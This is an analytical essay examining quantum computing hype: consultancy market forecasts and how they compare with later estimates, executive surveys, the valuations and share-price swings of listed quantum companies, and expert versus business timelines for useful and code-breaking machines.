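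The $15 billion "market" is mostly investment in the industry rather than sales. McKinsey counted $12.6 billion of investment in quantum start-ups in 2025, over 90% of it in computing. One of the largest deals was IonQ's purchase of another quantum company, Oxford Ionics, for about $1.1 billion, including IonQ shares.

McKinsey also uses this definition for 2035, when it expects a quantum computing market of $43–71 billion in "revenue and funding". On its web page, it describes the same figure as the market for hardware, software and services, without mentioning funding. It then multiplies the whole quantum technology market, $60–100 billion, by 20 to estimate that the companies could be worth $1.2–2 trillion on the stock market. Any funding counted in the market therefore adds 20 times its size to that estimate.

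Press coverage can add a further error. TechCentral.ie's *Quantum computing is reaching a commercial turning point, study finds* (2026) reported that investment had risen "more than tenfold" in a year. McKinsey reported a 6.3-fold rise, from $2.0 billion to $12.6 billion.

Researchers disagreed about earlier years too. For 2022, IDC (2023) estimated that customers spent $1.1 billion on quantum computing, including some related cloud services. Hyperion Research (2022), which specialises in high-performance computing, put the market at $614 million. Optics & Photonics News reported that the research firm Yole counted $46 million for cloud access and $65 million for hardware, together about a tenth of IDC's figure. A forecaster who starts from the highest estimate will reach a large total for 2030 even with a modest growth rate.

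### Old forecasts against later estimates

Estimates of past sales differ, so nobody can measure exactly how far off the forecasts were. But the worst forecasts missed by far more than the estimates differ from one another.

*Quantum Computer Market to Reach US$1.9 billion by 2023* (2018) announced a forecast by CIR, which described its work as "hype-free". CIR said that rivals had exaggerated the market by confusing government funding with business revenue. Hyperion Research (2023) put the 2023 market at $848 million, less than half of CIR's forecast.

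P&S Intelligence (2020) estimated quantum computing sales of $507 million in 2019 and forecast growth of 56% a year until 2030, which implies about $4.7 billion in 2024. Hyperion's estimate for 2024 is $1.08 billion (Sorensen, 2025, *Global QC Market Status and Prospects*), and McKinsey's is $0.7–1.0 billion.

| Forecast | Amount | Later estimate for the same year |
|---|---|---|
| CIR, 2018 | $1.9 billion in 2023 | $0.85 billion (Hyperion Research) |
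| P&S Intelligence, 2020 | About $4.7 billion in 2024 | $1.08 billion (Hyperion Research) |
| QED-C and Hyperion Research, from 2020 data | $0.83 billion in 2024 | $1.08 billion (Hyperion Research) |
| Doug Finke, 2021 | $1 billion by the middle of the decade | $1.1–1.4 billion in 2025 (McKinsey) |
| Hyperion Research, 2022 | $1.2 billion in 2025 | $1.4 billion (QED-C) |

P&S Intelligence overestimated both the size of the quantum computing market and its growth. It put the market at $507 million in 2019, but QED-C's *Global QC market projected to grow to over $800 million by 2024* estimated only $320 million for 2020. Even from QED-C's lower starting point, P&S Intelligence's growth rate of 56% a year would have given $1.9 billion in 2024, which was still far too high. P&S Intelligence expected machine learning to grow fastest, although no general quantum speedup for it was known, and said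 that banks were "quickly deploying this technology".

In a later forecast, P&S Intelligence cut its figure for 2030 from $65 billion to $5.3 billion, about a twelfth of the original. The new growth rate implies that the market in 2021 was smaller than the firm's original estimate for 2019. The firm does not mention the earlier forecast on the page that gives the new one. IDC was more open about its revision, attributing it to slow progress in hardware, interest rates and the appeal of generative AI. In 2021 it forecast $8.6 billion for 2027 (Statista, *Forecast size of the quantum computing market worldwide in 2020 and 2027*, 2021), and two years later it lowered this to $7.6 billion. The new forecast still implies about $3.6 billion by 2025, well above what McKinsey and QED-C later counted, though IDC's definition of the market may be wider.

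The most accurate forecasts came from people close to the industry. *Setting the scene for a quantum marketplace* (Ball, 2021) quoted a prediction by Finke, who runs a website that tracks quantum companies, alongside Honeywell's estimate that quantum technology could be worth $1 trillion over three decades. Finke's prediction was roughly right by McKinsey's count but about double BCG's. Hyperion's forecasts were modest and turned out slightly low, but the later estimates used to check them are mostly Hyperion's own.

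Hyperion's method is also simple enough to check. Hyperion estimates the current market from a survey of suppliers, then applies the same growth rate each year. In 2022 it multiplied $614 million by about 1.25 three times to reach $1.2 billion in 2025, and warned on the same slide that it was "dangerous to project out too far". The method works while growth is steady, but it cannot predict a breakthrough or a collapse. In the supplier survey for QED-C's *State of the Global Quantum Industry 2026* (2026), 54% of respondents saw some chance that research investment would fall by more than a quarter by 2031.

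Investors may expect much higher sales than the industry's own forecasters do. According to S&P Global, analysts expect IonQ, D-Wave and Rigetti to have combined sales of about $4.7 billion in 2030. BCG's basic forecast for the entire quantum computing market that year is $2.5 billion, and its optimistic one is $5 billion. IonQ has bought companies in other fields, which may explain part of the difference.

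### The same firms on other technologies

Consultancies have published very large forecasts for other technologies, and the size of those forecasts has not reliably predicted the results. Gartner forecast that blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies, would add about $176 billion of business value by 2025 and $3.1 trillion by 2030. The 2025 forecast cannot be properly checked because nobody measures such business value, but the best-known business projects offer little support for it. In 2022 IBM and the shipping company Maersk announced that they would close TradeLens, their blockchain platform for tracking cargo, because it had not become commercially viable.

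The metaverse, a proposed network of shared virtual worlds, did worse. In 2022 McKinsey estimated that it could generate up to $5 trillion by 2030, about half from online shopping. Some of those sales would presumably have happened on ordinary websites anyway. Gartner predicted the same year that a quarter of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse by 2026, and nothing close to that has happened.

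Generative AI, which produces text, images and software, has had a different outcome. In 2023 McKinsey estimated that it could add $2.6–4.4 trillion a year to the economy. McKinsey was right about the direction, since people and companies took up the technology quickly, but its estimate was of potential value with no fixed date, which makes it hard to prove wrong. Bobier and colleagues said that AI had "exceeded expectations" in science since BCG's 2021 forecast, and that this was one reason quantum computing had fallen short.

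McKinsey built its AI and quantum computing estimates in much the same way, by applying assumed percentages to what companies spend. Its highest estimate for quantum computing, $2.7 trillion, is slightly above its lowest for generative AI, even though generative AI was already in everyday use in 2023 and quantum computing still had no established commercial advantage in 2026. This method measures the size of the industries a technology might affect and is of very little use for judging whether the technology works.

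### What executive surveys measure

Surveys ask companies what they are doing, but the results depend on who answers and what the question means. In 2022 the consultancy EY reported that 48% of UK companies expected quantum computing to play a role in their business by 2025. Harris noted that the survey covered a small number of innovative firms, and that "play a role" can mean almost anything. McKinsey counted just over 300 organisations worldwide working with quantum companies in 2026. At the same London conference, the president of the vendor Quantinuum estimated that only 12 companies would use quantum computing in their daily operations that year.

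BCG's 2021 report cited another prediction from Gartner, that 20% of companies would budget for quantum computing by 2023, up from 1% in 2018. If this meant companies in general, it was far too high. Gartner may have meant only large companies, but an executive could not tell that from the sentence.

Tech Monitor reported in 2022 on a survey of 847 executives by the IT services company Capgemini. The survey found that 23% were working with quantum technology or planning to, and 2% said quantum computing was already available for a major application. Steven Schuchart, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, doubted that such answers meant much. If you ask a technology chief about "a buzzy technology, of course they'll say they're investing in it", he said.

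Vendors also pay for surveys. *Quantum Computing Early Adopters* (Sorensen, 2024) reported on more than 300 organisations and found "robust exploration and growing use" of quantum computing to optimise business processes. Its title page names D-Wave, which sells quantum computers for optimisation, as the sponsor. Sorensen is also responsible for Hyperion's restrained market forecasts, so the sponsorship may not have changed the data, but it probably influenced which question Hyperion asked.

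QED-C's survey covers 99 companies in the industry, most of which sell quantum products or services. Of those with customer partnerships, 78% called them successful, and none called them unsuccessful. QED-C did not survey the customers, who might answer differently. The report gives the same seven percentages for government partnerships as for customer partnerships. This could be a coincidence, but one table may be an accidental copy of the other.

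Some survey findings are correlations that don't establish cause and effect. BCG found that companies spending more than $1 million a year on quantum computing were three times more likely to develop intellectual property and twice as likely to be experimenting with AI. Large companies tend to do more of all three, so this does not show that a company would benefit from spending more on quantum computing.

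### Why advice to act now sells

In 1996 the management scholar Eric Abrahamson set out a theory of management fashion. Managers need to appear rational and up to date, but often cannot tell whether a new technique works. Consultants, business schools and business publishers compete to persuade them that a technique is the best available and that forward-looking companies are adopting it. Managers may adopt it because others have, and drop it when it no longer looks new. Abrahamson argued that a technique's popularity can rise and fall for reasons that have little to do with results, though he did not claim that fashionable techniques are useless.

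Quantum computing fits part of this theory well. McKinsey's reasons to invest include the chance to "improve company perception", which is close to what Abrahamson described. Customers in its survey complained that high-impact uses were not yet well defined, but many had budgets for quantum computing anyway. But companies can easily drop a management technique, whereas governments and hardware makers have invested heavily in quantum computing research, so its future depends less on managers' enthusiasm.

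Consultancies have also kept telling companies to hurry, even as the evidence has changed. In 2021 BCG warned that "no one can afford to sit on the sidelines any longer". Three years later it found no tangible advantage anywhere, so companies that ignored the warning had lost little except any experience they might have gained. In 2026 BCG and McKinsey again urged companies to act early, and McKinsey added that the cost of waiting was rising.

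Pollock and Williams call firms like Gartner "promissory organisations". A bad forecast does little damage to such a firm because managers who buy market forecasts often need a respectable number for a budget request, and the budget has been decided by the time the forecast proves wrong. Other firms can also cite a published forecast, as BCG did with Gartner's 20%, which gives the number more authority without adding evidence for it.

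### Does the hype cycle predict anything?

Gartner's hype cycle, with its peak, trough and recovery, is popular because it appears to show buyers when to act. A company that believes in the curve will read disappointment as a sign that useful products are coming. But the curve has no fixed timescale and doesn't show whether a technology will recover from the trough or disappear. In 2016, Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies that gave them reason to doubt the model.

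Investment in quantum start-ups does not follow the curve either. By McKinsey's count, it fell from $2.3 billion in 2022 to $1.3 billion in 2023, recovered to $2.0 billion in 2024 and jumped to $12.6 billion in 2025. The 2025 peak was more than five times the 2022 one and came before any commercial advantage had been established. Investment is only a rough measure of expectations, though, and the 2023 dip came when technology investment overall had fallen by half, according to Bobier and colleagues. BigDATAwire reported that Forrester had predicted a downturn in quantum investment, shortly before the largest rise on record.

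### Is an early start a cheap hedge?

The best defence of the consultancies is that a company can learn about quantum computing early for little money, and would lose a great deal if the technology succeeded and it was not ready. Bain says that experimenting has become cheaper and that entry costs are "relatively modest". BCG's global chair, Rich Lesser, argued to clients in 2025 that a company "can't just turn the lights on when the tech matures". Some preparation does take years, above all the move to new encryption. Training people who understand both chemistry and quantum algorithms may also take a long time.

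Whether a company should hedge by building a quantum team early depends on how much it gains from starting early, not on how valuable quantum computing will be. Suppose a small team costs $20 million over ten years, and there is a 10% chance that quantum computing becomes useful to the company in that time. If an early start would then be worth $300 million more than a late one, the expected gain is $30 million and the team is a good investment. If a late starter could hire people and rent machines quickly, so that an early start was worth only $50 million more, the expected gain is $5 million and the company should wait.

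McKinsey's own report gives reasons both to start early and to wait. It says that talent is becoming scarcer and that early users can secure patents, but also that companies can increasingly rent quantum computers through the cloud and reuse applications that others have built, which helps latecomers. About 48% of the companies in its survey spend under $5 million a year, which might be a hedge, but 7% spend more than $50 million and one spends $200 million.

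Some companies have taken a different view. In 2023 Matthias Troyer said that several firms, especially in finance, had cut or closed their quantum teams. His remark deserves attention because he worked for Microsoft, which had an interest in the opposite message, but he did not name the firms or say how many there were. BCG later found that 92% of the largest finance and insurance companies had begun investing in quantum computing, through trials, partnerships, hiring or shares in start-ups. Both can be true, because BCG's figure includes firms that do very little. A bank that closed a large team but kept one specialist to follow the research could still count as an investor. One specialist may be enough of a hedge for a bank whose only likely uses of quantum computing are ones with a quadratic speedup.

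## What moves the shares of quantum companies?

A company that follows a consultancy's advice on quantum computing usually risks only a trial budget, but an investor who believes the same forecasts can immediately buy shares in the companies that build the machines. *The landscape of quantum technology companies in 2026* (Seskir, Koçak and Aydinoglu, 2026) puts the stock market value of IonQ, which builds trapped-ion quantum computers, at about $13.4 billion on 16 October 2026. That was about 103 times the $130 million of revenue in IonQ's 2025 accounts.

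### How quantum companies reached the stock market

IonQ joined the New York Stock Exchange in October 2021 by merging with a SPAC (special purpose acquisition company), a listed shell with no business of its own. Its founders, called sponsors, sell shares to the public, usually at $10 each, and put the money in a trust. They then have about two years to find a private company to merge with. Shareholders who dislike the choice can take their money back with interest. If the merger goes ahead, the private company gets the shell's listing and whatever cash remains.

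Sponsors have a reason to prefer a poor merger to none, because they typically get about a fifth of the shell's shares for almost nothing and lose them if they don't find a company to merge with in time. Suppose a shell sells 30 million shares at $10 and its sponsors receive another 7.5 million. If the price halves after the merger, the public investors lose $150 million, while the sponsors still own shares worth $37.5 million.

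SPACs also made it easier to publish bold forecasts. Companies usually avoid revenue forecasts in an ordinary public offering, for fear of lawsuits, but SPAC merger presentations often gave them for five years ahead. IonQ's 2021 presentation forecast revenue of about $237 million for 2025. Actual revenue was a little over half that, and some of it came from companies IonQ had bought. In 2024 the US securities regulator took away the legal protection that SPACs had relied on for such forecasts.

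D-Wave and Rigetti, which makes superconducting quantum computers, went public in 2022 by merging with SPACs. The Finnish company IQM did the same in 2026, while Quantinuum held an ordinary public offering in June of that year. Seskir and colleagues found eleven listed quantum companies worth more than $500 million in October. IonQ was the largest, followed by Quantinuum at $9.6 billion. Six of the eleven had started trading that year, and all six were worth less than at the close of their first day.

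That is a poor record for anyone who bought on the first day, though people who bought earlier, at the offer price or through the shell, may have done better. The real record could be worse, since the list would leave out a new company that had fallen below $500 million. IonQ has done far better, with its market value rising to 7.6 times the $1.77 billion at its debut. But it has issued many new shares to raise cash and buy other companies, so someone who bought on the first day has gained much less.

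Listed companies are also a small part of the industry. Seskir and colleagues identified 1,092 companies founded to work on quantum technology, of which 935 are still active. Of the 275 founded between 2015 and 2019, 65 have closed or appear inactive. The largest private company, PsiQuantum, was valued at $7 billion in September 2025, but private valuations come from occasional funding rounds, so they do not show daily changes in investor opinion.

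The companies' businesses have changed too. Seskir and colleagues found evidence of defence work in the earliest records of 8% of the companies and in the latest records of 38%. Early records often contain little detail, which may exaggerate the change. Still, some people who buy "quantum" shares may also be investing in a defence supplier.

### What a price of 103 times sales assumes

A share price partly reflects expected future profits, so a high multiple of today's sales can be reasonable for a young company. Suppose IonQ's investors want a return of 12% a year. After ten years the company would have to be worth about $42 billion, 3.1 times its current value. If investors then paid ten times sales, a generous price for a mature company, IonQ would need revenue of $4.2 billion in 2036. That is 32 times its 2025 revenue, or growth of 37% a year for eleven years. If IonQ increased its number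 of shares by half in that time, it would need revenue of $6.3 billion to give investors the same return.

The value of a quantum company's shares depends on when useful machines arrive, how much customers pay for them and which company builds them. Nobody can show how any of this will turn out, and current sales are little guide to it, so a remark from a famous executive or a government announcement can change investors' guesses and move the share price.

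Share prices are more sensitive when the expected payoff is further away. At a discount rate of 12% a year, a payoff that comes four and a half years later than expected is worth 40% less today. Interest rates also matter more for distant payoffs. If the annual return investors demand rises from 12% to 13%, a payoff 15 years away loses about 12% of its present value, compared with 2% for one two years away.

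### Jensen Huang's twenty years

On 7 January 2025, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told an analyst that 15 years would be early for "very useful" quantum computers and 30 would be late, and that if you picked 20, "a whole bunch of us would believe it". The next day, shares in IonQ, Rigetti, D-Wave and Quantum Computing Inc. each fell by more than 35%, for a combined loss of over $5 billion, according to a Reuters story carried by Cyprus Mail (2025).

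Google had announced a new chip in December 2024, and all four companies' shares had at least tripled over the year. Rigetti's had risen by more than 1,800% before falling 46% in early trading, according to Axios' *Quantum computing stock bubble pops after Nvidia CEO warning* (2025). They still cost about ten times what they had a year before.

Most of the coverage left out Huang's reason. PC Gamer quoted him as saying that machines had too few qubits by a factor of 100,000 to a million. This was defensible at the time. Google's new chip had 105 qubits, and a widely cited estimate for breaking 2,048-bit RSA encryption was 20 million, about 190,000 times as many. Researchers cut that estimate to under a million later in 2025, which narrowed the gap without any new hardware.

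So Huang made a fair argument but offered no new evidence, and anyone could have made the same comparison a week earlier. A 40% fall would make sense if investors had pushed back their expected payoff by four or five years. More likely, many had no payoff date in mind and were buying because the price was rising.

Thomas Hayes, who chairs the investment firm Great Hill Capital, questioned Huang's motives. He told Reuters that Huang "did everything he could to sell the AI story", since money spent on quantum shares was not going into AI ones. Nvidia sells the chips behind most AI, but it also sells chips for simulating and controlling quantum computers, so it has a stake in both industries. Ivana Delevska of Spear Invest agreed with Huang's timeline even though her fund held Rigetti and IonQ. She called 15 to 20 years "very realistic" and compared it to the time Nvidia took to develop its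 own technology.

Huang softened his tone in March 2025, when Nvidia invited quantum executives to a "Quantum Day" at its annual conference. According to Fortune (2025), he said he had not realised that any quantum companies had listed shares and asked, "How can a quantum company be public?" He also suggested calling quantum machines scientific instruments instead of computers. Alan Baratz, who had an obvious interest in the matter as D-Wave's chief executive, objected that his company's machines already did real computing, according to ITPro.

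The shares did not regain their lost value after the apology. *Quantum-computing stocks fall again as Jensen Huang and other CEOs temper expectations* (Dyos, 2025) reported new falls, and *Mission accomplished* (Buntz, 2025) noted that two of the three shares it followed were still down by more than 50%. In June Huang said that quantum computing was reaching "an inflection point", and quantum shares jumped, although the technology had not made a decade's progress since January.

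### Government money in 2026

The Department of Commerce (2026) announced on 21 May that it had signed letters of intent with nine companies for $2.013 billion from the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip making. The government would take a minority stake in each company. Two chip manufacturers, IBM and GlobalFoundries, were to receive $1.375 billion for factories, and the other seven companies would share $638 million, mostly in awards of $100 million. Benzinga's *Why Are Infleqtion, D-Wave Quantum, Rigetti Computing Shares Surging In Thursday Pre-Market?* (2026) called all of this a $2 billion investment in nine quantum computing companies.

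Before the market opened, Infleqtion was up 25%, D-Wave 18% and Rigetti 15%. Quantum Computing Inc. rose 13% and IonQ 8%, although neither was due to receive anything. Buyers may have hoped that these two would be next, or bought every company they associated with quantum computing.

Letters of intent are not contracts. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* that the department signed final awards with five companies on 8 September for $775 million. GlobalFoundries was to get up to $375 million, and Rigetti, D-Wave, PsiQuantum and Quantinuum up to $100 million each. Infleqtion, whose shares had risen most in May, was not among the five.

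According to *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity* (Ivezic, 2026), D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum each gave the government shares worth the full $100 million of their award when they signed, but about half the cash depends on reaching milestones. A company that missed every milestone would have given up $100 million of shares for about $50 million. One that met them all would have sold shares at roughly the market price, leaving existing shareholders about where they started.

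An 18% rise adds $180 million to the value of a company worth $1 billion, which is more than its whole award, and D-Wave was probably worth several times $1 billion. The best argument for the rise is that government engineers had examined the technology and that government orders might follow. That may be worth something, but investors could not have known how much on the morning of the announcement.

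### Days without quantum news

Most days bring no announcement about quantum computers, but the shares still make large moves. The table shows the changes that news sites reported on seven days, some measured during trading rather than at the close.

| Date | Reported cause | IonQ | D-Wave | Rigetti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2025 | Huang's timeline | −45% | −47% | −48% |
| 21 May 2026 | US funding | +8% | +18% | +15% |
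| 18 August 2026 | Bond yields and cooler feeling about AI | −6% | −6% | −5% |
| 21 August 2026 | No company announcement | +7% | +7 to 10% | +9% |
| 12 November 2026 | Rigetti's chief executive on returns; inflation | −8% | −5% | −5% |
| 23 November 2026 | Huang's return to Nvidia | +14% | +15% | +17% |
| 24 November 2026 | Monday's rally fades | −5% | −9% | −7% |

The three shares moved in the same direction every time, although the companies build different machines and have different customers. On 12 November Rigetti's chief executive said that quantum computing could not yet prove a return on investment, and IonQ fell further than Rigetti. His remark was accurate and surprised nobody who followed the research. Moadel (2026) notes in *Rigetti Falls 5% After CEO Admits Quantum Can't Yet Prove ROI* that high inflation figures came out around the same time, so the remark may have had less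 effect than the headline implies.

News about Nvidia, not quantum computing, set off the rally on 23 November. The company had brought Huang back as chief executive 11 days after he resigned, and the Nasdaq index opened 7.3% higher, according to Morningstar's *AI Stocks Surge After Huang Returns to Nvidia* (2026). Quantum shares rose about twice as much as the index. Investors seem to treat them as a riskier version of AI shares, which also explains why Hayes saw the two as competing for the same money.

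On 21 August, five quantum shares rose by 7% to 10% while the sector's biggest exchange-traded fund (a basket of shares that trades as a single share) hardly moved, according to *Infleqtion Soars 10%, Rigetti Jumps 9%, IonQ Climbs 7%* (Moadel, 2026). Funds with "quantum" in their name often hold large chip and software companies, so a buyer may own very little of the companies in the headlines.

Even researchers can group companies by name. *A Quantum Reservoir Computing Approach to Quantum Stock Movement Forecasting* (Otieno, Zagoskin and colleagues, 2026) uses a small simulated quantum system to study 20 "quantum-sector" companies, including QuantumScape, which develops batteries, Quantum Corp, which sells data storage, and Quantum-Si, which makes protein-sequencing equipment. The researchers report more than 86% accuracy in predicting whether the number of shares traded would go up or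 down, which does not help predict the share price.

### Who profits from the commentary?

Share-tip sites earn money from readers' attention, so a daily price move is useful to them whether or not it means anything. The site 24/7 Wall St. published several of the articles used here for price moves. One of them, *D-Wave Declines 9% as Quantum Stocks Reverse Monday's Surge* (Moadel, 2026), puts a sponsored link to a retirement guide among its summary points and discloses that the publisher may earn money from such links. By the article's own figures, D-Wave had lost only about two-thirds of Monday's gain, and Rigetti and IonQ less than half of theirs.

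The same article also reports that D-Wave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $4.51 million, up 21% on a year earlier, and that its shares had fallen 74% since January. Bookings had risen 611% over nine months, though a single order for a large machine can multiply them. *Rigetti vs D-Wave* (Thoelcke, 2026), published on 2 December, said that each company's year depended on delivering one system in the fourth quarter. Its headline advertised "Quantum Stocks Under $10", but a low share price doesn't make a company cheap, because the company's value also depends on the number of shares. A company with 400 million shares at $7 is worth $2.8 billion, four times as much as one with 10 million shares at $70.

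Some of this writing reaches people who were not looking for share tips. In July 2026 a Pittsburgh television station published *Pentagon poured $151 million into technology most Americans have never heard of* (2026) in its news section. The article came from The Motley Fool, which sells share recommendations by subscription. It was more sober than its headline, and its summary called quantum computing "promising yet unproven".

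Bank analysts have a different conflict of interest, because they publish ratings and price targets for companies that may also pay other departments of the same bank to sell their shares or arrange takeovers. A 1999 study by Roni Michaely and Kent Womack found that when analysts recommended shares their own bank had brought to market, those shares went on to do worse than shares recommended by other analysts. In 2003 ten large firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle US charges over such conflicts, and analysts now have to disclose them.

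Quantum companies are good customers for banks because they need to sell shares often. In October 2025 IonQ raised $2 billion through JPMorgan at $93 a share, with warrants (rights to buy more shares later) included. JPMorgan had also invested in Quantinuum. It makes sense to check the disclosures at the end of a research note before relying on its price target, though these ties don't show that JPMorgan's analysts were biased.

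Quantum companies benefit from a high share price even when they have little to sell. Raising $2 billion at $93 a share took about 21.5 million shares. At half the price it would have taken 43 million, and existing shareholders would have given up twice as much of the company. Quantum Computing Inc. announced a $100 million share sale in the same week as Huang's remark, Quartz reported. If the company spends the money well, an inflated share price can fund real research at the expense of the people who bought the new shares.

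Executives and early investors can also sell their own holdings. In December 2024, about three weeks before the crash, Barron's reported that D-Wave's largest investor had sold $79 million of shares. Selling does not prove that an insider has lost faith, since executives receive much of their pay in shares and often schedule sales months ahead. But an executive who predicts a great future for the company while selling its shares should expect questions about both the prediction and the sales.

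### A short seller's case against IonQ

Short sellers profit when prices fall. They borrow a share, sell it, and hope to buy it back for less before returning it. If they sell at $40 and buy back at $30, they keep $10, minus the cost of borrowing. If the price rises, they lose money, with no limit on how much. Someone who had sold $1,000 of Rigetti shares short before their 1,800% rise would have lost $18,000. Short sellers therefore have a strong reason to look for problems that enthusiasts miss, and an equally strong reason to describe them as dramatically as possible.

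IonQ's shares fell 9% on 3 May 2022, the day Scorpion Capital, a short-selling firm, published a 183-page report attacking the company. Scorpion called IonQ's 32-qubit computer a "hoax" and said that much of the company's revenue came from organisations connected to it. The report relied heavily on interviews with unnamed people, and Scorpion disclosed that it would gain if the shares fell.

IonQ replied that the report contained inaccuracies and mischaracterised its business and progress. Shareholders sued, citing the report as evidence that the company had misled them. A federal court in Maryland dismissed the case in 2023, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2025. The appeals court held that the report could not be treated as having revealed the truth to the market, because it used anonymous sources and Scorpion stood to profit from it and did not vouch for its accuracy. The court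 did not decide whether Scorpion's claims about the machine were right.

IonQ has sold access to working machines for years, so the word "hoax" was too strong. But in 2020 it announced 32 qubits as part of "the world's most powerful quantum computer", and the Aria machine it later offered through Amazon's cloud service had 25. An investor who read the report and the reply would have done well to ignore the strong language and ask which machine customers could use and how many errors it made.

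### When a long shot is worth buying

The best argument for owning these shares is compatible with most of the sceptics' points. An investor can lose no more than the price of a share, but can gain many times that. If IonQ needs to be worth $42 billion on average in ten years to justify its October price, a 10% chance of being worth $400 billion is nearly enough, even if it is otherwise worth nothing. Venture capitalists invest on this basis, and expect most of their companies to fail.

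The 10% estimate is easy to get wrong. It could combine a 50% chance that quantum computing becomes a huge industry within ten years with a one-in-five chance that IonQ would lead that industry. If IonQ's chance of leading is only one in ten, the overall chance is 5% and the company is worth about $6.4 billion today, less than half its October value. Nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, can tell whether the chance is one in five or one in ten. The payoff is uncertain too. To be worth $400 billion at ten times sales, IonQ would need revenue of $40 billion a year, which is at least 40% of the $60–100 billion that McKinsey forecasts for the whole quantum technology market in 2035.

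Buying shares in several companies reduces the risk of choosing the wrong one, but the winner may not be a listed company focused on quantum computing. PsiQuantum is private, and IBM and Google are so large that success in quantum computing might barely move their shares for years. Investors may still profit before anyone builds a useful quantum computer if a larger company buys the one they own. In October 2026 Intel agreed to buy the quantum software company Classiq for about $1.9 billion, with up to $350 million more if it meets certain targets, according to Seskir and colleagues.

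An investor who can wait 15 years has a reasonable case for putting a small part of their savings into several of these companies. The case is much weaker for buying shares in just one company after their price has risen nineteenfold in a year, because the price may already include most of the payoff. A good case for investing also isn't evidence that the public claims are true. Shares can be a sensible gamble even when the company's press releases exaggerate, and HSBC's bond trial would be hype whatever IBM's shares did afterwards.

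## How far apart are expert and business timelines?

How long investors in quantum companies must wait depends on which milestone they are waiting for. A quantum advantage need not be useful. A commercially useful machine has to be worth more to a company than it costs, and a code-breaking machine has to run Shor's algorithm on the encryption in use today. Commentators often apply the date for one milestone to another. Researchers and business people disagree most about when commercial use will arrive. Their dates for code-breaking are now fairly close, and some hardware researchers expect it sooner than the consultancies do.

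### Dates from four groups

Researchers seldom put a date on commercial use. In a November 2024 panel discussion, written up in *Future of Quantum Computing* (Aaronson, Childs and colleagues, 2025), Scott Aaronson said that within a decade quantum simulations could realistically interest materials scientists and chemists. He called commercial usefulness a "higher bar" and gave no date for it. Andrew Childs was more cautious, saying "it is unclear what the applications of quantum computers will be". Aaronson has since become more alarmed about code-breaking. According to Ivezic (2026), in *Aaronson Warns*, he reported in April 2026 that hardware experts now expected a code-breaking machine by around 2029.

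IBM's published roadmap gives dates for the machines it plans to build, but not for any profits from them. In June 2025, its targets were 200 logical qubits in 2029 and 2,000 in 2033.

Executives and managers tend to give earlier dates. KPMG's *Q-Day* (2026) repeats Google executives' projection that practical uses such as drug discovery would be within reach in five years. BriefGlance's *Quantum Threat Looms as Cryptographic Readiness Lags* summarises a survey by the security company Entrust in which 54% of US cybersecurity practitioners expected quantum computers to be able to break common encryption within five years.

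Among analysts, Forrester's *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely* forecasts both commercial use and code-breaking by 2030. As evidence for commercial use, it cites examples such as Procter & Gamble, which cut an optimisation job from hours to minutes with software that combines quantum and classical methods. Forrester concedes that such results "aren't fully quantum breakthroughs", and a combined program can save hours even if the quantum part contributes nothing. Project Eleven, a start-up that helps cryptocurrencies prepare for quantum attacks, gives 2033 as its main forecast for code-breaking, with alternative scenarios of 2030 and 2042. Share analysts rarely name a date, but the sales they expect from IonQ, D-Wave and Rigetti in 2030 would require many paying customers by then.

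| Group | Any advantage | Commercially useful machine | Code-breaking machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Interesting simulations by about 2034 (Aaronson, 2024) | No date | About 2029 (hardware experts, according to Aaronson) |
| Company roadmaps | 2023 (IBM, in 2022) | No date, but 2,000 logical qubits in 2033 (IBM, in 2025) | No date |
| Executives and managers | – | 2025 (48% of UK firms in EY's 2022 survey); about 2030 (Google executives); about 2045 (Nvidia's Jensen Huang) | By about 2031 (54% of Entrust's US respondents) |
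| Investors and analysts | – | 2030 (Forrester) | 2030 (Forrester); 2033 (Project Eleven) |

Useful chemistry and code-breaking may need quantum computers of about the same size. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026) estimates that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take about 1,330 logical qubits and a billion Toffoli gates, which are especially resource-intensive logical operations. Chemistry calculations beyond the reach of classical computers would take about 1,100 logical qubits and between 50 million and a billion similarly demanding operations. So a vendor that promises useful chemistry by 2030 would contradict itself by telling customers that their encryption is safe for decades.

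The two machines might not become valuable at the same time. An intelligence agency could use a code-breaking machine immediately, but a chemical company would first have to find a product that needed such accurate calculations.

### What happened to the predictions of 2022

Several dates given at The Economist's London conference in May 2022 have now passed. Harris reported that IBM planned, according to its roadmap, to solve a problem faster than a classical computer could simulate it in 2023 and to have a 4,158-qubit chip in 2025.

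Researchers using classical computers soon matched IBM's 2023 experiment, and later matched one of the three claims IBM made in July 2026. If the other two claims stand, IBM was about three years late.

IBM never built the 4,158-qubit machine. It unveiled a chip with 1,121 qubits in December 2023 and then turned to smaller chips with lower error rates. In March 2026, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues) still put the most advanced processors at a few hundred physical qubits at most. Missing the target probably did little harm, because a qubit count alone is a poor guide to what a machine can do.

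The business predictions were less accurate, above all the expectation EY found among 48% of UK companies that quantum computing would play a role by 2025. *Quantum computing* (Powrie, 2025) is a personal assessment of the field by a physicist who works as an aerospace engineer. She wrote that the machines were clearly not ready for real-world use. When she asked friends and colleagues when quantum computers would be part of everyday life, their answers ranged from two years to never.

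EY's claim could be true only if "a role" is read generously, perhaps to include merely thinking about quantum computing. At the same conference, Quantinuum's president estimated that 69% of companies were thinking of heading towards the technology. Bayer's chief information officer said he was "not seeing commercial value yet on the scale of the investment", though the company would go on investing. Nobody can check the Bank of America director's "bigger than fire" remark, because he gave no date or measure.

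Harris also reported that most people in the field at the time agreed that modelling an important enzyme would take a machine with millions of qubits, perhaps 10 to 15 years away, and that breaking RSA would probably take longer. It is too early to judge the enzyme forecast, which falls between 2032 and 2037, but the estimate of the machine's size is already out of date.

### What 26 researchers answered

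The longest-running survey of expert opinion on quantum code-breaking comes from the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that studies risk in finance. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani of the security company evolutionQ have run it every year since 2019. For the latest edition, the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, dated March 2026, they surveyed 26 researchers from universities and companies. On average, the researchers put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 28–49% within 10 years and 51–70% within 15.

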